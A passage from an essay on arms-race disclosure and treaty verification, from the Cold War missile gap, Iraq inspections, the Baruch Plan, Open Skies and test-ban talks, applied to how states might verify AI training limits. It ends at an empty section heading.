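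Kahan and Long think Khrushchev's main motive was to correct the balance quickly, though he may also have wanted to protect Cuba, gain an advantage over Berlin and restore his reputation at home. There is less evidence that exposure sped up the Soviet programme for intercontinental missiles. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* listed 18 complexes by October 1963. Work on all of them had begun before December 1961, so the Soviet Union must have planned most of them before Gilpatric spoke.

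Emery-Xu and colleagues see the missile gap as a case in which private information made a race more dangerous. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, and they argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing how few it had. The early years fit this account, since Kennedy's first defence plan tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

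Events after September 1961 fit less well. The United States now knew it was far ahead but kept to the same plan. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, called the build-up a hedge against the missiles that Soviet factories might still produce. By the time of his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. He said in the speech that security required planning for the "worst plausible case". A government that plans this way worries about what its rival could build next, so an accurate count of the rival's current weapons does little to calm it.

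The missile gap is an imperfect test of either model. Both describe a race to be first with something that is dangerous to build, whereas the superpowers were competing over numbers, and the main danger was war. Both also leave out the possibility that a state's disclosures will be false or disbelieved, and Khrushchev spent four years exaggerating Soviet strength. The United States learned the truth from satellites and a spy, and then used it to put pressure on the Soviet Union, which was the weaker side.

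### What decides the answer for AI

Whether this knowledge makes a race safer depends most on how close the rivals are. Suppose a country leads by 0.6 but believes it leads by only 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5 and no luck, it will run a 60 per cent risk of disaster when it could have run none. Accurate news of its rival's weakness would let it slow down. Something similar happened in the Second World War, when the United States feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

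If the two countries really are close, the same openness could make both less careful. An intelligence explosion could turn a close race into one with a clear leader within months, because a follower that stays the same length of time behind falls further and further behind in ability. Disclosure would then be most likely to cause careless racing early on, and would later give the leader room to take precautions. But in both models the follower can only race or lose. A real state that learned it was hopelessly behind might also consider a preventive attack.

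The follower might not give up the race either. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when the other player had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead.

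This is weak evidence about states. The researchers looked for the effect of falling behind only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect was statistically significant in just one of their two most complete analyses. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a follower will relax once it learns how far behind it is.

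Decisiveness is harder to judge. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, which would make the race early and uncertain, so disclosure would help. AI has since advanced much faster than that. The race becomes very decisive if a small lead in automated research compounds, as it would in an intelligence explosion, but luck still matters a great deal if the next big advance depends on an unpredictable discovery. Nobody has measured m for AI, and two governments could hold quite different beliefs about it.

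Enmity may well be high. Rendall and colleagues expect that officials could accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. To be completely safe, a leader needs twice as large a lead at an enmity of 1 as at 0.5. Making losing less frightening therefore helps whether or not the states disclose anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the possibility of offering technology to a follower that agrees not to race.

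In both models, each side also chooses its safety level only once and cannot respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

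If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they can keep each other to a safe pace without an outside authority. The leader stops at whatever distance from the safety threshold it judges worth the risk, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When both are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety research does.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a product. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to race ahead. Knowing a rival's progress makes this kind of race safer because each side can respond when the other speeds up.

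## How proof of compliance can weaken the state that gives it

A state usually has to let outsiders examine its factories, bases or computers to prove it is keeping an agreement. The outsiders may also learn where to aim their missiles or how to copy what they see. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets is called the transparency–security trade-off. It helps explain why states turn down agreements that would make both sides richer and safer.

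### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

If two rivals build up their forces equally, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer, so they would do better to agree not to. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) asks why such agreements are so unusual. The common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole one, because a state can make cheating visible by giving its rival enough access. States must also have some reason to refuse that access.

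In one model, a state (the builder) could develop a new weapon. Its rival (the monitor) can respond, at some loss to itself, by attacking, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons. Under a deal, the builder agrees not to develop the weapon, and in return the monitor gives it better terms in their other disputes.

The deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that the builder expects to lose by cheating:

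$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G-k$

The right side is the expected gain from cheating for one period, where λ is the chance that the work produces the weapon, G is what the weapon would be worth to the builder compared with punishment, k is the cost of the work, and δ reduces the value of what comes later. On the left, S is what the two states save by having a deal, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The builder loses this reward if it finishes the weapon, which it cannot hide, or if the monitor detects the unfinished work, which happens with probability τ.

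The deal also has to meet a security requirement. Once its inspectors have looked around, the monitor must still prefer the deal to using what they learned in a war or an arms race. It must also have enough left to offer the builder, which could otherwise expel the inspectors and start work on the weapon. Both are possible only if

$1+\delta W-k+\delta[\lambda N+(1-\lambda)V] \le \dfrac{1}{1-\delta}$

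W is what the monitor could get from a conflict after inspecting its rival. N is what the builder could get once armed, and V is what it could get if the deal collapsed before then. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and later.

### When no level of inspection works

Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the prizes are worth 10 in total. A war now would be worth 6 to the monitor and 3 to the builder, and would destroy the remaining 1. With the weapon, the builder could get 9. Each period of work on the weapon reduces the builder's payoff by 0.05 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Without a deal, the monitor does better by attacking at once than by waiting.

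The table applies Coe and Vaynman's two conditions to this case. It assumes that the monitor can detect nothing without inspections, and that any gain in the monitor's prospects in war from inspections is an equal loss for the builder. This gain is proportional to the chance of detection.

| Military benefit of perfect inspections | Detection chance the monitor needs | Highest detection chance that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
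|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 53% | 76% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 59% | 30% | No |

In the last row, no level of inspection is both safe and able to deter cheating, so more trust or better drafting would not help. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would make war so attractive to the monitor that no terms could satisfy both states, while those light enough to be safe would miss 70 per cent of attempts to cheat.

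If inspections have no military benefit, a deal is always possible, even over a decisive weapon that one state could finish quickly and its rival could counter only slowly. When the rival sees everything immediately, a state that cheats gains no more than it would have gained without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the two world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low some British stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

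The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed that inspectors monitor a single production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

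The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their third case, Iraq, shows in the most detail what a government may fear from inspectors.

### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations said it would lift sanctions on Iraq only if Iraq gave up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors from a new UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency were to confirm that it had done so. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam Hussein expected them to make a few visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave.

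The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* recounts that Iraq destroyed its weapons that summer, but secretly, so no inspector could vouch for it. Iraq also kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme. Inspectors learned of these only after Saddam's son-in-law fled the country in 1995 over a family dispute. Iraq had also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, this was because the government thought sanctions would last as long as the inspectors stayed.

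Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and it used the inspections to spy. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that American agents worked inside the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. In one 1996 operation, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters and hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

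A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons. In a separate eavesdropping operation, the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons but kept the rest. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the government.

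Thorough inspections were dangerous for Saddam because the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also protected him. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he lived in them, and inspectors who walked through could learn how his guards operated. In recordings that American forces captured, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to a request from the inspectors would endanger the government. Coe and Vaynman note that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

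There are competing explanations. Many analysts thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons, though Coe and Vaynman say the captured records contradict this. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq saw no way to escape sanctions, since new admissions made their removal less likely and denials kept them in place. Saddam's officials also did not reliably do what he wanted, and still behaved as if they had something to hide after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. And Saddam may not have seen how much he needed to prove because, according to The Foreign Service Journal, he assumed the United States already knew the truth.

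These explanations are compatible with a fear of spying, but they suggest that safer inspections would not have been enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because it expects a reward, and Iraq had little reason to expect one.

Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted complete inspections and there would have been no war. Debs and Monteiro had argued that inspectors could never prove the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did prove it, at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, where no Iraqi government could keep it out. Historians disagree about why the United States invaded. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes one school that stresses the fear of weapons and terrorism and another that stresses the wish to preserve and extend American dominance.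 If the second school is right, perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

One of Coe and Vaynman's remedies is a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state has complied. Iraq also shows the risk of this remedy, because American intelligence infiltrated the United Nations teams there even though the UN was supposed to be neutral.

### Why missiles are easier to limit than biotechnology

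The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies and attributes much of the difference to two properties. Inspectors have to look more closely when military use is hard to tell from civilian use, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used in the armed forces and ordinary industry.

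| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it in wide use? | What states have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits that satellites can check |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships and aircraft | Yes | Yes | Limits that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Biotechnology | No | Yes | A ban with no inspection system |
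| Large AI data centres | Only in part | Yes | No limits so far |

Missiles moved into the group that is easiest to verify as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and nuclear warheads. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads, so the United States no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart.

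Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. But they stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little else there. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

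Biotechnology has both problems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as difficult a case as biotechnology, because military and civilian systems look alike and AI is spreading into almost everything. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, so they are extrapolating from other cases. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places large AI data centres between missiles and biotechnology in difficulty. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to find, but it may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers in the same week. To measure the size of a training run, an inspector might have to study the chips, the network traffic and the run itself. That inspection would also reveal how quickly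 the state could mobilise its computers in a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

### Better sensors and better spies

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) argues that when the sensor stays outside the country, new technology often solves the problem by letting monitors see more. A satellite photographs a base whether or not there is a treaty, so using its pictures to check compliance creates no new danger.

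A state that allows monitoring tools inside its borders has to know exactly what they collect. A fixed camera is fairly reassuring, since both sides can agree on its view and resolution. A human inspector is less so, because inspectors remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes. AI is worse still, because the host cannot tell what a rival's software might infer by combining harmless-looking measurements with other intelligence, and the rival cannot prove the software's limits without revealing how it works. AI can also produce convincing false images and records, which gives inspectors a reason to ask for more access.

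In 2021 Vaynman also doubted that AI was reliable enough for some of this work. Models have improved a lot since then, which makes them more useful to monitors and more worrying to hosts. Vaynman suggests that rivals develop monitoring software together from the start, so that each knows what the software can do.

Daley argues that in an AI agreement these problems would make each other worse. His example is a deal in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A state that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal can use this doubt to demand stricter proof, as opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban did. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

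Progress in AI would speed up this cycle. Even a series of simple totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail, and a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with a better model. More efficient training would also let a state build a more dangerous system without crossing the agreed limit, so the limit would need constant revision. No AI agreement has yet tested this argument, which rests on theory and the history of nuclear negotiations.

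Daley proposes monitoring that can separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, a property he calls filterability. The missile sensor of the 1980s had this property because it revealed one fact about each missile and little else. For AI, engineers would have to establish what a monitoring device reveals beyond its intended output, including when a rival queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. The inspected state would also be able to check what the device had collected and kept. Daley concedes that some information will always leak, and that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a determined government. He thinks it would slow the cycle but not stop it.

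### Are the stakes high enough to accept the exposure?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about an agreement not to build superintelligence. They accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail, but argue that both states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, because a race to build it could end in war, loss of control over the AI, or a few people seizing power at home. States with this much to lose would tolerate inspections that revealed some secrets, and would not need perfect proof of compliance.

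In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that even the winner would be badly off. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence may not believe this.

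High stakes also help with only part of Coe and Vaynman's problem. If an unrestrained race is more dangerous, a deal is worth more, so the monitor can deter cheating with a lower chance of detecting it. But its inspectors could still learn just as much at each site.

To limit what inspectors learn, Katzke and Futerman propose keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. States accepted a similar arrangement in the nuclear deal between Iran and other powers. Inspectors closely watched reactors and centrifuge plants but had no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. This protected Iran's military secrets but left Iran places to hide forbidden work.

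For AI, such gaps become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient, because a military data centre too small to matter today might matter within a few years. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence on much smaller clusters or across many scattered ones.

Separate buildings also don't protect the research itself. The most valuable secrets in a training centre are often its methods, and an inspector could remember some of them. Fewer of these secrets would be at risk if both states had agreed not to train the most advanced systems. But inspections could expose the methods that kept the leader ahead if the states only reported their progress while they continued to race. Katzke and Futerman's reply is therefore much stronger for a ban on superintelligence than for openness during a race. Daley doubts that a country expecting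 its lead to bring lasting dominance would have any reason to agree to such openness.

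## Openness and inspection proposals since 1946: what states refused and what they accepted

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if every country would put its atomic work under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused. Governments later turned down several milder proposals for openness too, but they agreed to treaties that let officers from a rival country inspect their nuclear missiles. Comparing what they refused with what they accepted suggests what a similar agreement on AI would have to overcome.

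### An agency that would own the dangerous plants

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was finished, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the science with everyone and keeping only the manufacturing and military details secret.

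Five consultants to the State Department produced the first detailed plan in March 1946, in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They began by studying inspection and concluded that it would fail if nations stayed free to make bomb materials. Most of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a weapon, so inspectors would have to watch nearly everything. The consultants thought a single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Industrial secrets would leak, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work, and noted that inspectors could not look for a machine if they had never heard of the principle behind it.

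The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made explosive material, and it would do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant the Authority didn't run would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

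The plan also called for the United States to share its knowledge in stages. It would first explain enough theory for other governments to judge the proposal. It would release more when the Authority began work, and could hold back weapons research until last. The consultants admitted that the first disclosures might help a dishonest government build a bomb, but thought they might save it only a year or so, or no time at all, because the industrial work would still take many years.

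They considered this risk acceptable because other countries would end the American monopoly anyway, probably within five to twenty years, and the United States would keep plants and stockpiles on its own soil throughout the transition. The early disclosures also contained little that Americans would have kept secret permanently. A committee of leading Manhattan Project scientists had already recommended releasing all of this information, either at once or eventually, for the country's own benefit.

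Part of the plan relied on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which would make the fuel very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never worked out.

### Which should come first, control or disarmament?

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch accepted most of the plan but added penalties. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left these out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also wanted the five great powers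 to give up their Security Council veto on atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working, but one of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that this was unfair because the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. He said it would have to show both at once, and the United States could then decide whether to continue the game. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why Americans should go on making bombs in the meantime.

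Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: a treaty would ban atomic weapons first, and states would discuss how to check compliance later. The treaty would require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months, and only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. A committee would meanwhile organise the exchange of scientific information. In July, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled home that the Soviet proposal was a way to avoid the issue of inspection.

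So each side wanted the other to be the first to take a step that would be hard to reverse. If the Soviet Union had revealed its mines and laboratories, it could not have made them secret again. The United States could have built new bombs after destroying its old ones, but until they were ready it would have had nothing to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered less because, as Wallace and several other critics pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war without a Security Council vote. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nothing came of the vote because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

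### What the two governments said in private

Soviet records suggest that no version of the Baruch Plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, examines cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because the country seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed within two days.

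Holloway thinks Stalin probably gave his quick approval because he wanted a respectable alternative to the American plan while he built his own bomb, rather than as a real concession. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb project. That recollection is late, but it fits what another Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, said at the time. He privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

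American officials were not eager for openness either. In June 1946 one State Department office observed that the United States might not want "unhampered inspection" of its own military sites. According to a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later published by the State Department, there was no realistic way to inspect for bombs. The paper recommended guarding information about industrial atomic energy as closely as the bomb itself. In August, two months after Baruch promised that the bombs would be disposed of, his delegation had still not decided whether any should be kept, according to State Department minutes.

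Many of these officials also felt no urgency. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. A joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

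Negotiating was also risky for the United States, because open talks might have exposed its secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium and revealed that it had far fewer bombs than outsiders supposed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, since Stalin would have seen any monitoring thorough enough for the Americans as a mortal threat. They acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. No one ever tested the plan's central idea, that an international agency should own what inspectors cannot reliably watch.

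The United States shared some atomic knowledge without any agreement. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to define what scientists could now discuss, and believed the report would help the Soviet Union little. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors at Hanford. Groves had the passage cut from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

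### How the United States cut off Britain

During the war, Britain paused its own bomb project and sent its scientists to join the American one. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum promising full and effective cooperation. British officials soon complained that they were not getting the information they needed. According to a State Department record, the Americans replied that nothing should be allowed to endanger the talks at the United Nations, which aimed to share knowledge with all countries.

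Congress then wrote this refusal into law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally held out the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that by the time Truman signed it in August 1946, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, and the term covered civilian as well as military information. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed sharing industrial information among its aims, but Congress first had to declare that effective international safeguards existed, and that was unlikely after the Baruch Plan failed.

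Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952 despite the secrecy. The secrecy also came too late to stop Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, who had already passed the American project's secrets to the Soviet Union. His case gave opponents of sharing a fair argument, since each new partner is another possible source of leaks. The law also shows that a leader's promise to share may depend on legislators who took no part in making it.

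### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. He said this would protect both countries from surprise attack. The proposal was limited to transparency, since it required no disarmament and would not have taught either side how to build anything.

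The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the offer as a scheme for spying. He had much to hide, because American analysts were overestimating his bomber force, as they later would his missile force. His son Sergei later wrote that Khrushchev feared an enemy who discovered how weak the country was might be tempted to attack. The Soviet Union would also have given up far more secrecy than it gained information, because anyone could already buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in newspapers.

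The refusal protected the Soviet Union only briefly. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country without permission the next year, and satellites followed in 1960. When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, the superpowers had been photographing each other from space for decades, so aerial photographs could reveal little new.

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, also restricted flights to approved cameras and other sensors, and ordinary photographs could show nothing smaller than about 30 centimetres. Officers from the host country flew on board, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The treaty had 34 members and mattered most to the smaller ones, which had no spy satellites. Members flew more than 1,500 missions after it took effect in 2002.

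The United States then withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that America's allies would not share their pictures with Washington. The limits on cameras and the mixed crews had kept both countries in the treaty for 18 years, but they did not resolve disputes over where the aircraft could fly or who would see the pictures.

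### Three inspections or seven

By the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air were easy to detect from a distance, but an underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about twenty visits a year. By early 1963 they were asking for seven, and Khrushchev was offering three.

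The two governments also misunderstood each other. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had hinted that two to four visits would be enough, but Kennedy wrote to him that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev said he was offering two or three to help Kennedy get a treaty through the Senate. He still suspected the inspectors would spy, and felt misled when the Americans asked for more.

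How much difference would four extra visits have made? Suppose that 50 tremors a year could be either earthquakes or explosions, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. The chance that they reach the site of at least one secret test is then:

| Secret tests that year | With 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, though they might also visit the site of a secret test and find nothing. Seven visits are better than three against a long series of tests, but neither number would deter a government that needed only one test. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a single secret test could do and how much a cheating government would fear being caught. Seismographs cannot measure either, and Daley describes both numbers as political judgements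 about how much uncertainty to accept.

Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled that summer for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. To win over the military and the Senate, Kennedy promised an energetic programme of underground testing, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons.

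### Who decides when verification is good enough?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher writes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that during the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proof that inspections worked before it would accept any limit on weapons. In the early 1950s, a government committee chaired by Oppenheimer suggested looking only for major violations, which would require no more openness than the Soviet Union could tolerate. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed a similar idea in 1961, that verification was adequate if it could deter a militarily significant violation or reveal one in time to prevent harm.

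This standard made agreements possible, but people still disagree about what is significant. A government that expects its rival to cheat at every opportunity will see danger in a gap that another government would ignore. Gallagher argues that opponents of a treaty often disguise such political disagreements as technical objections that nobody can disprove.

A state can weaken the tremor from a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. To cheat on a test ban this way, it would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from escaping. In the long dispute over this method, Daley explains, opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat would manage all this, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Both sides used genuine science, but it could not determine how much risk to accept.

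Shared technical work can still narrow the dispute. From 1976, seismologists from rival blocs in the Group of Scientific Experts worked out how to exchange and analyse earthquake data, and tested their methods on a trial network of stations in many countries. When governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996, they already had the design of a worldwide monitoring system. The network they built detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

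The experts' success did not bring the treaty into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and doubts about verification were among the main objections. Daley still recommends that American and Chinese specialists start joint tests of AI monitoring before their governments take fixed positions. The specialists might have less than two years during an intelligence explosion, and he warns that they could not take twenty, as the seismologists did.

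### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators began work on an inspection protocol in 1995, and by 2001 their chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. International teams would have visited occasionally to check the declarations, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

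In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. America's European allies wanted to continue, but the talks collapsed.

The drug industry's fears had some basis. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn from the layout, the equipment or a stray sample how a company grows its microbes, and that knowledge can be worth more than the plant itself. Russian teams had visited plants owned by the American company Pfizer in an earlier exchange, and the industry remained firmly opposed to routine inspections. Supporters of the protocol answered that hosts could have limited what visitors saw. Inspectors already visited chemical companies on such terms under the 1993 convention on chemical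 weapons.

The United States also worried about exposing its biodefence work. Six weeks after the American refusal, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts. American officials said both projects were defensive and legal. Inspections might still have revealed to other countries which attacks the United States feared most, or made its research look like a weapons programme. The report does not prove that these projects caused the refusal, but it shows what the United States might have had to declare.

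The third dispute was about sharing technology. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment. They argued that countries that accepted inspections should be able to buy what they needed for medicine. The United States feared that looser controls would help some of these countries build weapons. Because the talks combined transparency with knowledge sharing, disagreement over either one gave some states a reason to block the other.

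The United States objected that inspections would be both too weak and too intrusive. Both could be true, because inspectors can learn a great deal about a legitimate laboratory and still miss a fermenter in a shed. Inspectors of AI research could likewise learn the secrets of a large data centre and miss a small data centre elsewhere.

### The missile inspections that both sides accepted

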